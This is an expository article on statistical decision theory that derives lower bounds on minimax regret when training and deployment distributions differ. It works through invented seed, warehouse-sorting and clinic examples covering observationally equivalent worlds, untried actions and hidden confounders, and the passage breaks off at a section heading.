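# Lower bounds on the regret of learned policies under distribution shift

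## Worlds, learners, welfare and regret

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which data were collected and the conditions in which someone uses them to make decisions. For example, doctors may apply a trial's results to patients older than those in the trial, or a bank may lend in a recession using a formula it fitted to boom years. A lower bound on regret under distribution shift limits how well any method can turn the data into decisions. For any method, there is a possible state of affairs, consistent with the data, in which its decisions fall short of the best available ones by at least the amount of the bound.

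The mathematician Abraham Wald built most of the underlying theory between 1939 and 1950. Econometricians later worked out how well a decision maker can do when even unlimited data would not be enough to answer the question the decision depends on.

### The decision problem

This section illustrates its definitions with an invented example. A seed company has years of harvest records from farms in a valley and must now advise farms on a ridge, where nobody has grown its new variety. The old variety yields the same on the ridge in any soil. The new one thrives if the ridge soil holds water and fails if the soil drains, and the valley records would be the same in either case.

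A *world* (statisticians say "state of nature") fully specifies how the training data arise and how much welfare each action yields at deployment. S is the set of worlds under consideration, and s is a single world in it. For the seed company, S contains two worlds, one in which the ridge is moist and one in which it is dry.

In world s, the training data X come from a probability distribution Pₛ, the *training distribution*. A *policy* π assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each situation. A *learner* L is any rule, possibly randomised, that turns the training data X into a policy L(X). Learners include fitting a model and then acting as if it were true, tossing a coin, and recommending the old variety regardless of the records. Manski (2022) points out in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that Wald's version of this definition includes every mapping from data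 to action, even those that never estimate anything.

The *welfare* of a policy is its true expected value at deployment. Let u(z, a, s) be the value of taking action a in situation z when the world is s, and let Qₛ be the *deployment distribution*, from which the situations now come. Then

V(π, s) = E[ u(z, a, s) ], with z from Qₛ and a from π(z),

where E stands for the average over those draws. If actions alter later situations, as watering a field does, the average runs over whole sequences of situations and actions.

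*Regret* is the welfare of the best policy in a world minus the welfare of the policy in use:

R(π, s) = max over π′ of V(π′, s) − V(π, s).

Regret is a technical term here, not a feeling. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of the econometric work on policy choice, suggests imagining a policymaker who must fully compensate everyone harmed by a wrong decision. Worst-case regret is then the most compensation the policymaker could owe.

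Because the data are random, a learner's regret in a world is an average over the samples that the world might produce:

R(L, s) = E[ R(L(X), s) ], with X from Pₛ.

Its *worst-case regret* is the largest value of R(L, s) over all s in S. *Minimax regret* is the smallest worst-case regret that any learner can achieve:

R* = min over L of max over s in S of R(L, s).

Because R(L, s) is an average, a guarantee about it applies to the procedure and not to any particular recommendation, as Opocher stresses. An unlucky sample can still lead a good procedure to a bad policy.

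In the expression L(X) the world s does not appear. A learner has no access to the world except through X, so if two worlds give X the same distribution, the learner's policies have the same distribution in both, and the bound follows from that fact. It does not help to collect more valley records. Unlimited data would reveal Pₛ exactly and nothing beyond it. Tjalling Koopmans, the economist who introduced the term "identification" in 1949, based his definition on this thought experiment: suppose that someone already knows the distribution of the observations, and ask what remains open. Manski puts the answer as a set. Knowledge that the training distribution is P shrinks S to

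S(P) = { s in S : Pₛ = P },

the worlds that would all have produced P. If one world is left, the data identify it. If several are left, this is *partial identification*. A finite sample ordinarily does not shrink S at all, since it refutes a world only if that world makes the sample impossible.

Someone who knows the training distribution P can draw artificial samples from it and give them to any learner, so knowing P is at least as useful as having a sample of any size. Manski derives the corresponding inequality: minimax regret for a decision maker who knows P, and may randomise, is never larger than for one who has only a sample. A lower bound for the decision maker who knows P therefore also holds for one who has only a sample, whatever its size.

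### Three ways to judge a learner

A learner usually does well in some worlds and badly in others, and there are several ways to combine these results into one score. The seed company can take one of three actions: recommend the new variety, the new variety with irrigation (which costs something on a moist ridge and saves part of the crop on a dry one), or the old variety.

| Action | Welfare, moist | Welfare, dry | Average at even odds | Worst welfare | Regret, moist | Regret, dry | Worst regret |
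|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New variety | 13 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| New variety, irrigated | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Old variety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

A Bayesian places a *prior* q on the worlds, meaning a probability for each, and picks the learner with the highest average welfare:

max over L of Σ q(s) · E[ V(L(X), s) ].

At even odds, that is the new variety, but the choice depends on the prior. The company chooses the new variety if it gives the moist ridge a probability above 0.4, the irrigated planting if the probability is between 0.375 and 0.4, and the old variety if it is below 0.375.

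Maximin needs no prior. It ranks learners by their welfare in the worst admitted world,

max over L of min over s of E[ V(L(X), s) ],

and so selects the old variety, which yields 5 come what may. Minimax regret needs no prior either, but it measures each learner against what was achievable in the same world. The old variety forgoes 8 on a moist ridge. The irrigated planting never forgoes more than 3, and it wins. Allowing the company to randomise among the three actions changes none of these results.

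In a 1951 review, Leonard Savage, a statistician who had worked with Wald during the war, presented minimax regret as Wald's own rule, although textbooks tend to credit it to Savage and credit Wald with maximin. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces Wald's scheme from a 1939 paper to the 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*, which Savage was reviewing. Wald assigned a loss to every pairing of a decision with a true state and called the average loss over samples risk. He proposed the decision function whose largest risk is smallest, as a reasonable solution when no prior exists or nobody knows it. Savage's review defined the loss of an act in a given state as its regret, which is the most that any act could earn in that state minus what this act earns.

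The two readings can be reconciled. On Giocoli's account, the correct decision in Wald's set-up has zero loss whatever the state. The best attainable welfare is therefore the same in every world, and Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, observes that maximin and minimax regret coincide under that condition. The criteria differ when "loss" means negative income, as in the table, where the best attainable welfare is 13 in one world and 5 in the other. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, has a section on the confusion between these two meanings of loss. In 1951 he called the income version "ultrapessimistic", and by his 1971 preface he had given up on minimax rules altogether.

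Wald constantly used priors as mathematical tools, but he did not assume that a true prior exists. He showed that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax solution is also the Bayes solution for some prior. In the table, for example, the irrigated planting minimises worst-case regret, and a Bayesian would also choose it at odds between 0.375 and 0.4.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

An upper bound on worst-case regret limits one learner's regret in every admitted world, so its proof must cover all of them. A lower bound on minimax regret means that every learner has at least that much regret in some admitted world. A few worlds are enough to prove it, because the worst-case regret over all of S is at least as large as the worst-case regret over any subset of S. The difficulty is finding worlds that are hard enough. Opocher describes the usual method as constructing particular data-generating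 processes on which no alternative rule can achieve a lower worst-case regret.

Both bounds can be computed by hand for the seed company's problem. The irrigated planting has a regret of 3 on both a moist ridge and a dry one, so minimax regret is at most 3. For the lower bound, we average each option's regrets with weight 0.4 on the moist ridge and 0.6 on the dry ridge. The average is 3 for the new variety, 3 for the irrigated planting and 3.2 for the old variety, so every random mixture of the three averages at least 3. The valley records have the same distribution in both worlds, so any learner chooses among the three options with the same probabilities in each, and its average regret is also at least 3. The larger of its two regrets is at least this average, so no learner has a worst-case regret below 3, and minimax regret is exactly 3.

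The upper and lower bounds on regret often differ. Researchers then settle for showing that both shrink at the same rate as the sample grows, up to a constant factor. This shows that no method can improve on that rate, but it doesn't give the exact regret.

Opocher reports a common criticism of minimax reasoning, that the worlds in its proofs can be far-fetched, and treats this as a drawback of assuming very little. The criticism is fair, and it suggests how to challenge a particular lower bound, which is only as convincing as the case for including its worlds. If good evidence justifies removing the dry ridge from S, for example, the seed company's minimax regret drops from 3 to zero.

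### Uncertainty, ambiguity and kinds of shift

A model of treatment choice separates the uncertainty that more trial data would reduce from the uncertainty that would remain. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2023) considers a planner who has run a trial on one population and must decide what fraction δ of another population to treat. The average effect of the treatment is θₑ in the trial population and θₜ in the target population. The trial gives an estimate of θₑ with standard error σ. The planner knows only that θₜ lies within a distance k of θₑ. The regret from treating a fraction δ is θₜ(1 − δ) if the treatment helps the target population and |θₜ|δ if it harms them.

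Suppose that θₑ is 2 and k is 6. A larger trial makes σ smaller, and an infinite one would identify θₑ exactly, but the effect in the target population could still be anything from −4 to 8. A planner who treats a quarter of the people loses 6 if that effect is 8 and 1 if it is −4, and extending the same trial cannot show which is true.

The doubt that σ measures is *uncertainty*, which comes from the finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The doubt that k leaves can amount to *ambiguity*. Manski uses that word for a decision in which the true world is only partially identified and no action dominates the others, meaning that none does at least as well as every alternative in all the remaining worlds. Partial identification alone does not create ambiguity. If k were 1, the target effect would be known only to lie between 1 and 3, but treating everyone would be best throughout that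 range, so not knowing the exact effect would cause no regret. When there is ambiguity, the remedies are stronger assumptions or a different kind of data, which for the seed company might mean a soil survey of the ridge.

Most of the work on policy choice that Opocher reviews assumes that the data come from the same population the policy will apply to. That assumption fails under distribution shift, which takes several forms.

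- A shift in the inputs changes which situations come up: ridge fields are steeper and stonier than valley fields.
- A shift in the labels changes how outcomes go with inputs, so that a soil reading that went with a good harvest in the valley goes with a poor one on the ridge.
- A shift in the dynamics changes what an action does to the situations that follow, as when a watering that kept valley soil damp for a week keeps ridge soil damp for a day.
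- A shift in the available actions adds options that nobody took in training, or removes some that people relied on.

None of these creates ambiguity by itself. If the company knows that the ridge gets half the valley's rain and how each variety responds to rain, it can recompute the best planting and lose nothing. The loss arises when worlds with the same training distribution have different best policies after the shift.

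## The bound when the training data are identical

Suppose a warehouse trains a sorting system on its past records. Every red parcel in the records was light and went on the shelf, and every blue parcel was heavy and went on the floor. Two rules fit these records equally well. The correct rule may be to sort by colour, because couriers collect red parcels from the shelf, or by weight, because heavy parcels strain the shelf. Then the warehouse changes supplier, and every new parcel is red and heavy.

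The table uses invented figures for the welfare of each action on one new parcel.

| Action | Welfare if colour matters | Welfare if weight matters | Regret if colour matters | Regret if weight matters | Sum of regrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Floor | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ask a person | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The records have the same probability distribution whichever rule is true, so the two worlds are *observationally equivalent*. The best action is the shelf in one and the floor in the other. If we leave out the option of asking, we can calculate in a few lines how much any learner must lose.

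### Two worlds and two actions

Let world 1 be the one in which colour matters and world 2 the one in which weight matters. The best action is a₁ (the shelf) in world 1 and a₂ (the floor) in world 2. The *welfare gap* D₁ is what a learner loses in world 1 by taking a₂, and D₂ is what it loses in world 2 by taking a₁. Here D₁ is 0.8 and D₂ is 0.4.

1. The learner's action depends only on the training data and perhaps on some coin tosses of its own. The data have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner takes a₁ with the same probability p in both.
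2. In world 1, a₁ costs nothing and a₂ costs D₁. The learner's regret there is (1 − p)D₁.
3. In world 2, a₂ costs nothing and a₁ costs D₂. The learner's regret there is pD₂.
4. Now average the two regrets, with weight D₂/(D₁ + D₂) on world 1 and D₁/(D₁ + D₂) on world 2. The average is

   [(1 − p)D₁D₂ + pD₁D₂] / (D₁ + D₂) = D₁D₂ / (D₁ + D₂),

   and p has dropped out.
5. The larger of two numbers is never below a weighted average of them. So every learner has a regret of at least D₁D₂/(D₁ + D₂) in one of the worlds.

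A learner with p = D₁/(D₁ + D₂) has exactly this regret in both worlds. If S contains only these two, minimax regret is therefore

R* = D₁D₂ / (D₁ + D₂),

which comes to D/2 when both gaps equal D. For the parcels it is 0.32/1.2, or about 0.267, and a system achieves it by choosing the shelf two times in three. Admitting further worlds can only raise R*.

The derivation does not use the sample size. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves a case of this bound for learners that receive the exact distribution of a demonstrator's behaviour and so have no sampling error. In the example, both gaps are 1/2, and every learner has a worst-case regret of at least 1/4. A learner that copies the demonstrator always takes the same action and has a worst-case regret of 1/2.

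The formula is easier to read upside down:

1/R* = 1/D₁ + 1/D₂.

R* lies between half the smaller gap and the full smaller gap, however large the other gap is. Suppose the gap for putting a parcel on the floor when colour matters were 40 instead of 0.8. The best system would then choose the shelf 99 per cent of the time, and minimax regret would rise only from 0.267 to 0.396. So the lower bound is large only if both gaps are large. If only one is large, a learner can almost entirely avoid that mistake and accept a small loss in the other world.

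### Randomised and deterministic learners

A learner that gives the same answer regardless of the sample has p equal to 0 or 1. Its worst-case regret is D₂ if it always takes a₁ and D₁ if it always takes a₂, so the best it can guarantee is min(D₁, D₂). For the parcels this is 0.4, which the system gets by always using the shelf. A fitting procedure that settles on one of the two rules as records accumulate has the same limit, and it may settle on the rule with the larger worst-case regret, 0.8.

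Randomising doesn't require a separate coin. As Manski points out, a rule that is a fixed function of the sample is still random before the sample arrives. Suppose half of the training parcels were red, and the system puts new parcels on the floor only if the first two records are both of red parcels. It then uses the floor with probability 1/4. Its regret is 0.2 if colour matters and 0.3 if weight matters, so it guarantees a regret of at most 0.3 rather than 0.4. The first two records contain no information about which rule is true, and the system uses them only as a source of randomness.

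A warehouse with many parcels could also divide them, putting two thirds on the shelf and one third on the floor. The expected regret is the same as when a single coin toss decides where they all go, but the spread is much smaller. If colour matters, a single toss for a thousand parcels loses either nothing or 800, while the division always loses about 267. *Stable Policy Learning* (2026) uses a fixed half-and-half treatment rule in this way to match its lower bound, though in worlds that are only nearly equivalent. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the general case for dividing a population between two treatments. Assigning everyone to one treatment rules out one type of error but leaves the other at full size, while a split makes both errors but reduces the size of each.

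With two actions, the formula for R* also covers any number of worlds, as Manski shows. D₁ and D₂ are then the largest advantages that each action has over the other in any world consistent with the data. For example, suppose credible assumptions place the recovery rate between 0.3 and 0.9 under treatment A and between 0.5 and 0.6 under treatment B, and any combination of the two rates is possible. A's largest advantage is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and B's is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If everyone must get the same treatment, choosing A minimises worst-case regret, at 0.3. Maximin selects B instead, because its lowest possible recovery rate is higher. If patients can be divided between the treatments, giving A to four in every seven reduces worst-case regret to 0.12/0.7, or about 0.171.

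Infinitely many worlds are possible in this example, but two of them determine the minimax regret. In one, A achieves 0.9 and B achieves 0.5; in the other, A achieves 0.3 and B achieves 0.6. When there are only two actions, some pair of worlds always gives the exact minimax regret for a decision maker who knows the training distribution.

### Any set of actions

With more than two actions, a single probability p no longer describes the learner. The proof carries over if we replace the gaps with a quantity that covers every policy. The *separation* of two worlds is the smallest possible sum of a policy's regrets in them:

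sep(s₁, s₂) = min over π of [ R(π, s₁) + R(π, s₂) ].

Let P be the distribution that both worlds give to the training data X. For any learner L,

R(L, s₁) + R(L, s₂) = E[ R(L(X), s₁) ] + E[ R(L(X), s₂) ]

= E[ R(L(X), s₁) + R(L(X), s₂) ]

≥ sep(s₁, s₂),

with X drawn from P throughout. The second line merges two averages into one, which is legitimate because both are averages over the same distribution. The third line holds because, whatever policy L(X) turns out to be, its two regrets add up to at least the separation. The larger regret is at least half the sum, so

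max[ R(L, s₁), R(L, s₂) ] ≥ ½ · sep(s₁, s₂).

Nothing in this argument restricts the number of actions, the size of the model or the amount of computation.

Because the bound is general, it can be lower than the exact minimax regret. In the last column of the parcel table, the separation is 0.4, so the bound is 0.2, whereas the exact value without asking is 0.267. For the seed company, the regrets add up to 5 for the new variety, 6 for the irrigated planting and 8 for the old variety. The separation is the smallest of these sums, 5, so the bound is 2.5, whereas minimax regret is 3. The policy with the smallest sum cannot have a regret above that sum in either world, so if only the two worlds are admitted, minimax regret is at most the separation, which is twice the bound.

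The bound is loose because it weights the worlds equally. Other weights often give a better bound, and with finitely many actions and randomised learners, the best weights give the exact minimax regret. This is why the two-action proof used unequal weights and the seed company's calculation used 0.4 and 0.6.

A policy usually has to handle many situations, most of which may cause no difficulty. If both worlds have the same deployment distribution and an action in one situation does not affect the next, we can find the smallest sum of regrets for each situation separately and average the results over that distribution. If only a tenth of the new parcels were red and heavy and the rest resembled the old ones, the separation would fall from 0.4 to 0.04.

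Classification gives an even simpler case. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, considers a set A of inputs that never occur in training but have positive probability Q(A) at deployment. Two labelling rules give opposite labels on A and agree everywhere else. The training data are the same under both rules, so a learner must produce the same predictor, and Zhao concludes that this predictor is wrong on A under at least one rule. Each prediction on A is wrong under exactly one rule, so the probabilities of an error on A under the two rules add up to Q(A), and one of them is at least Q(A)/2.

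### Actions that do tolerably well in both worlds

Two observationally equivalent worlds with different best actions are not enough for a substantial bound, because a third action may be nearly as good as the best in both. Asking a person is such an action, since it is never the best choice for a parcel but never a terrible one.

A deterministic system that always asks has regrets of 0.3 and 0.2. It guarantees 0.3, where the best guarantee without asking was 0.4. A randomised system can do better by asking four times in five and otherwise using the shelf:

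- if colour matters, its regret is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24;
- if weight matters, its regret is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.24.

No system can improve on this. With weights of 0.4 on colour and 0.6 on weight, the average regret is 0.24 for the shelf, 0.24 for asking and 0.32 for the floor, so every mixture of the three has an average regret of at least 0.24. Allowing the system to ask therefore lowers minimax regret from 0.267 to 0.24. The separation stays at 0.4, because the two regrets add up to 0.5 for asking and only 0.4 for the shelf.

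Now suppose that asking had a regret of only 0.05 in either world. The shelf would still be the best action in one world and the floor in the other, and confusing them would still give a regret of 0.4 or 0.8. But the separation would drop to 0.1, and minimax regret to 0.05. A bound calculated from the two best actions alone would be more than five times the correct value.

How useful a compromise is also depends on the decision rule. With the original figures, the deterministic minimax-regret rule is to always ask, and the randomised version is to sometimes use the shelf instead. A randomised maximin rule is to ask six times in seven and use the floor once, which gives an expected welfare of about 0.629 in either world. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) describes the same mismatch between deterministic minimax regret, randomised minimax regret and maximin,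 and concludes that a rule is optimal only relative to a chosen criterion.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) shows that if some policy succeeds in every world where success is possible, then a policy that minimises worst-case regret does so too. The result assumes that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that the gap in welfare between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread within either class. It holds because the successful policy never has more regret than the spread within a class, while failing in a world where success was possible gives regret of at least the gap between the classes. Under these conditions, no pair of worlds can produce a lower bound above the spread within a class, even if every world has a different best policy.

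### A learner that experiments

So far the learner has received a fixed batch of records. A learner that can choose its own experiments may escape the bound, depending on what those experiments can reach.

In *ExpEvolve*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) study systems in which a language model repeatedly writes programs and uses an evaluator's scores to write better ones. One of their theorems covers a system that may run experiments only in a source environment, but whose final program is judged in a target environment. The theorem considers two possible worlds and assumes that, in the source environment, every program the system could try has the same distribution of scores in both. It also assumes that, in the target environment, each world has a different best program, which beats all other programs by at least Δ. Then, however many programs the system tries, its expected regret in the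 target environment is at least Δ/2 in at least one of the worlds.

The *transcript* is the complete record of the programs tried, the scores received and the program finally submitted. The proof shows by induction that the transcript has the same distribution in both worlds.

1. Before the first trial the transcript is empty, so there is nothing to distinguish the worlds.
2. Suppose the transcript after t trials has the same distribution in both. The learner picks the next program using only that transcript and its own randomness, so its choice also has the same distribution in both.
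3. Given that choice, the score has the same distribution in both worlds, by assumption. Hence so does the transcript after t + 1 trials.
4. The learner chooses its final program from the completed transcript. The final program therefore has the same distribution in both worlds.

Any program other than the best one for a world has regret at least Δ in that world. The probabilities of submitting world 1's best program and world 2's best program add up to at most one, so at least one of them is at most 1/2, and the expected regret in the corresponding world is at least Δ/2.

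Step 3 requires the whole distribution of scores to match, not just the averages. If the averages matched but the scores varied more in one world, a learner could tell the worlds apart by repeating a trial and measuring the variation. The induction also works in an environment with memory, where earlier trials affect later results, but the next observation must then have the same distribution in both worlds, given the entire transcript so far and the action just taken.

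The sorting system could experiment in the same way if the warehouse let it choose where to put each training parcel and scored each placement. It might put light red parcels on the floor and heavy blue ones on the shelf a million times. If the scores had the same distribution whichever rule was true, the system would still learn nothing about where to put a heavy red parcel.

The situation is different if the training warehouse stocks a few heavy red parcels but the system never picks one up. Chen and colleagues prove a companion theorem for this case, in which two explanations of the scores agree on every program the system has tried but differ on others it could have tried. The bound is again Δ/2 while the system keeps to programs on which the explanations agree, but here it can remove the bound by trying programs on which they differ. At least one of the two best programs must be among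 those on which they differ. Otherwise, each would have the same score under both explanations, and the same one would be ahead under both.

Chen and colleagues claim in their first theorem that a single world is bad for every number of trials, but their proof fixes the number first, so the bad world may change with it. For example, a learner could submit world 1's best program after an even number of trials and world 2's best after an odd number, and then neither world would be bad every time. The proof does show that for any given number of trials, the learner's regret is at least Δ/2 in one of the worlds, which is enough for the minimax bound.

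The condition that the best program beats all others by Δ almost never holds literally, because adding a comment to the best program produces a different program with the same score. The condition is meant to exclude programs that compromise between the two worlds. The separation excludes them with a weaker assumption, that every program's regrets in the two worlds add up to at least Δ. The bound of Δ/2 then follows, even if several programs tie for first place.

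### What the proof assumes

The argument has four premises, and each one enters at a definite point.

- Both worlds are in S. A world outside S cannot raise minimax regret. If the warehouse can rule out colour, it uses the floor and has no regret. The inequality for the sum of the two regrets would still be true, but nobody would have a reason to care about the regret in the excluded world. Thinking a world improbable is different from excluding it, and raises the question of which criterion to use.
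- The two worlds give the training data the same distribution. Without this, the two averages in the proof are over different distributions and cannot be merged. The learner might then use a₁ mostly in world 1 and a₂ mostly in world 2. If the distributions are close but unequal, a weaker bound survives.
- No policy does well in both worlds. If one does, the proof remains valid but its conclusion is worth little. When the separation is zero, the conclusion is only that regret is at least zero.
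- The learner has no other information about which world it is in. X has to include everything that reaches the learner before it acts. A note from the manager, a label on a shelf or the sight of a shelf collapsing under the first new parcel would all count, and if their distributions differ between the worlds, so does the distribution of the enlarged X.

The last premise is easy to violate without noticing. Chen and colleagues illustrate their theorem with circle packing, where a program must place circles without overlaps. The source evaluator tolerates a tiny overlap, perhaps one part in a million, and the target evaluator tolerates none. They suggest that two hypotheses could produce identical scores under the tolerant evaluator while disagreeing about which program is best under the exact one. This applies to a learner that sees only the scores, but one that can read the circles' coordinates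 has other information, because it can check for overlaps itself. Their other example fits the premises better. A shortcut feature predicts the correct label perfectly in a public benchmark but not in the private test. A learner that has only the benchmark cannot find out which feature to trust.

A learner's built-in preferences are not information in this sense. If engineers designed the sorting system to favour weight over colour whenever both fit the records, it would use the floor for the new parcels in both worlds. The proof already covers this learner, which has p = 0. Its regret is zero if weight matters and 0.8 if colour matters. A built-in preference determines in which world the regret occurs. It lowers worst-case regret below the bound only if the engineers had grounds for excluding the other world, which would contradict the first premise.

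### How the bound differs from a no-free-lunch theorem

Zhao observes, under the heading "No free lunch under arbitrary shift", that without assumptions linking training to deployment, a predictor can be perfect on all the training data and arbitrary on new inputs. "No free lunch" usually refers to a different result. The best-known such theorem for supervised learning, which David Wolpert published in 1996, shows that every learner has the same average error on inputs outside the training set when all possible ways of labelling the inputs count equally.

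The two-world bound concerns the worse of two specified problems, not an average over all problems, and some learners can still do better than others. If the system cannot ask, always using the floor gives a worst-case regret of 0.8, always using the shelf gives 0.4, and mixing the two in the right proportions gives 0.267. A plain average over the two worlds also ranks the shelf ahead of the floor, with regrets of 0.2 and 0.4. Zhao's pair of opposite labelling rules is a special case in which such an average produces a tie, because every prediction on A is wrong under exactly one rule.

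Because of this difference, a common reply to no-free-lunch theorems does not apply to the warehouse. The reply is that almost all of the labellings in the average are patternless, while real problems have structure that a good learner can exploit. That may be a fair response to a uniform average over every labelling. In the warehouse, however, "red parcels go on the shelf" and "light parcels go on the shelf" are both simple, structured rules, so a learner that favours simple rules still has to choose between them.

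## Equivalence from untried actions and hidden causes

The warehouse's two worlds produced the same records because colour and weight always went together. Two worlds can also produce the same records because nobody took the action that would distinguish them, or because whoever chose the actions knew something that wasn't recorded. Either can happen when a learner takes over decisions that people used to make.

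### An action that nobody tried

Yu's bound of 1/4 comes from a simple pair of worlds. Each has one situation and two actions, 0 and 1. The outcome is a number between 0 and 1 and is also the welfare. The demonstrator who supplies the data always takes action 0.

| | Outcome of action 0 | Outcome of action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| World 2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In both worlds, every observation in the data is action 0 with outcome 1/2. Both welfare gaps are 1/2, so minimax regret is 1/4. An exact imitator never takes action 1, so its regret in world 1 is 1/2. A single trial of action 1 returns either 1 or 0, which identifies the world and lets the learner choose with zero regret from then on, leaving aside any loss from the trial itself.

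Yu's main interest is a type of robot controller that first predicts the future, often as video, and then infers which action goes with that future. It is tempting to think that such a system must have learned what its actions do. Yu proves that if it fits the demonstrations exactly and samples from the futures it has learned to predict, it takes each action exactly as often as the demonstrator did. The proof is one line of probability:

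Σ P(future) · P(action | future) = P(action),

where the sum runs over the futures that the demonstrator's own behaviour produces. In the example, this controller never takes action 1 either, and its worst-case regret is also 1/2.

The figure of 1/2 for the familiar action makes the bound as large as it can be. If action 0 yields v instead, and action 1 could still yield anything from 0 to 1, the welfare gaps are 1 − v and v, and the two-action formula gives

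R* = v(1 − v).

With v = 0.9, minimax regret is 0.09 and the imitator's worst-case regret is 0.1. Copying an excellent demonstrator therefore leads to little regret, even if the demonstrator never tried some actions.

When v = 0, the bound disappears. Yu uses this case in a different proof, where action 0 yields 0 in both worlds and action 1 yields 0 in one world and 1 in the other. A learner cannot identify the effect of action 1 from the data, but it has no regret in either world if it always takes that action.

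### A hidden cause

Now suppose the records contain many examples of every action. A hypothetical clinic treats an illness with either a tablet or an injection, and records each patient's treatment and whether the patient recovered. The doctors could also see which patients were frail, but they never wrote it down. Half the patients were frail, and the doctors gave the tablet to four in five sturdy patients and one in five frail ones.

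Frailty makes no difference to recovery in world 1 but a large difference in world 2. The table gives the expected numbers among 200 patients.

| Group | Patients | Recoveries, world 1 | Recoveries, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy, tablet | 80 | 56 | 64 |
| Frail, tablet | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| **All on the tablet** | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Sturdy, injection | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Frail, injection | 80 | 40 | 32 |
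| **All on the injection** | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| If all 200 took the tablet | 200 | 140 | 110 |
| If all 200 had the injection | 200 | 100 | 130 |

A learner sees only the totals in bold, which are the same in both worlds. In world 1 the tablet is better by 20 percentage points. In world 2 the injection is better by 10 points for both sturdy and frail patients. The tablet has the better record there only because the doctors mostly gave it to people who were likely to recover anyway. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

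The welfare gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so minimax regret is 0.02/0.3, or about 0.067. A learner achieves this by giving the tablet to two-thirds of patients. A learner that takes the totals at face value gives everyone the tablet and has a regret of 0.1 in world 2.

The numbers must be chosen carefully, because a hidden cause often changes the size of an effect without changing which action is best. In Yu's version, the demonstrator sees a hidden coin toss and takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In one world the outcome equals the action, and in the other it is 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Both worlds produce the same data, but action 1 is best in the first and ties with action 0 in the second, so a learner that always takes action 1 has no regret in either world.

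### One limit for both problems

Untried actions and hidden causes leave the same kind of gap in the data. No record shows what would have happened to a patient under the treatment they didn't get.

In the clinic, 70 of the 200 patients took the tablet and recovered, 30 took it and did not recover, and the other 100 never took it. If all 200 had taken it, between 70 and 170 would have recovered, or 35 to 85 per cent. By the same reasoning, the range for the injection is 25 to 75 per cent. Without any knowledge of how the doctors chose, we cannot rule out any combination of rates within these ranges. The tablet's largest possible advantage is then 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.6, the injection's is 0.75 − 0.35 = 0.4, and minimax regret is (0.6 × 0.4)/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.24.

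The sum of the two advantages is 1 for a reason. The range for each treatment is as wide as the share of patients who did not get it, and with two treatments those shares add up to 1. So for any two actions with outcomes between 0 and 1, and no assumptions about why people chose as they did,

D₁ + D₂ = 1 and R* = D₁D₂ ≤ 1/4.

Yu's pair of worlds reaches this maximum with an untried action. The clinic comes close although its doctors used both treatments equally often.

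However, the worlds that give the 0.24 figure are hard to believe. In one of them, everyone who had the injection would have recovered on the tablet, and nobody who took the tablet would have recovered with the injection. The frailty explanation is far more ordinary but gives a bound of only 0.067. The bound one can defend for the clinic therefore depends on how strong a hidden cause one is willing to assume.

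### Observing an action and setting it

Causal inference has a notation for what goes wrong at the clinic. P(recovery | tablet) is the recovery rate among patients who happened to take the tablet. P(recovery | do(tablet)) is the rate that would result if someone gave the tablet to everybody. In world 2 the two calculations are

P(recovery | tablet) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70,

P(recovery | do(tablet)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

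Both lines use the same recovery rates, 0.8 for sturdy patients and 0.3 for frail ones, but weight them differently. Among patients who took the tablet, 80 per cent were sturdy, compared with half of all patients. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the general rule that setting a variable from outside removes the influence of everything that normally causes it. In a diagram where arrows run from causes to effects, this means deleting every arrow that points into the variable.

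A learner that replaces the doctors causes a distribution shift by choosing the treatment itself. The patients and drugs are the same, but the link between frailty and treatment is gone. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) classify passive observation of other agents as "seeing" and the effects of one's own actions as "doing". They accept that passive data can sometimes answer questions about actions, but only with causal knowledge.

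Yu lists three conditions under which observing and setting give the same answer.

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that the recorded action would produce if somebody set it.
- Conditional exchangeability: among cases that look alike to the learner, the choice of action is unrelated to how each case would turn out under either action.
- Positivity: every action that the learner might take has some probability of occurring in the data, in every situation where the learner might take it.

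The untried action violates positivity, and the way the clinic's doctors chose treatments violates exchangeability. Both conditions would hold if the doctors had chosen each patient's treatment by tossing a coin.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, check the same conditions for language model training data in which people mark which of two answers to a prompt they prefer. Their example of a hidden cause is expertise. Medical experts ask niche questions, which tend to elicit answers full of jargon, and they also like jargon more than other people do. If the users who write the prompts also judge the answers, the comparisons on niche topics come mostly from experts, and fitting a model to them reveals little about what a worried patient would prefer.

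Positivity is even harder to satisfy here, since almost every answer a model will write is a text that nobody has judged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar get round this by assuming that a limited set of features, such as topic, tone and accuracy, fully determines the reward, and that every combination of those features occurs in the data. If professional topics only ever came with a formal tone, an informal answer to a professional question would be an untried combination of features, and its effect would be unknown, like that of an untried action.

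### The causal hierarchy theorem

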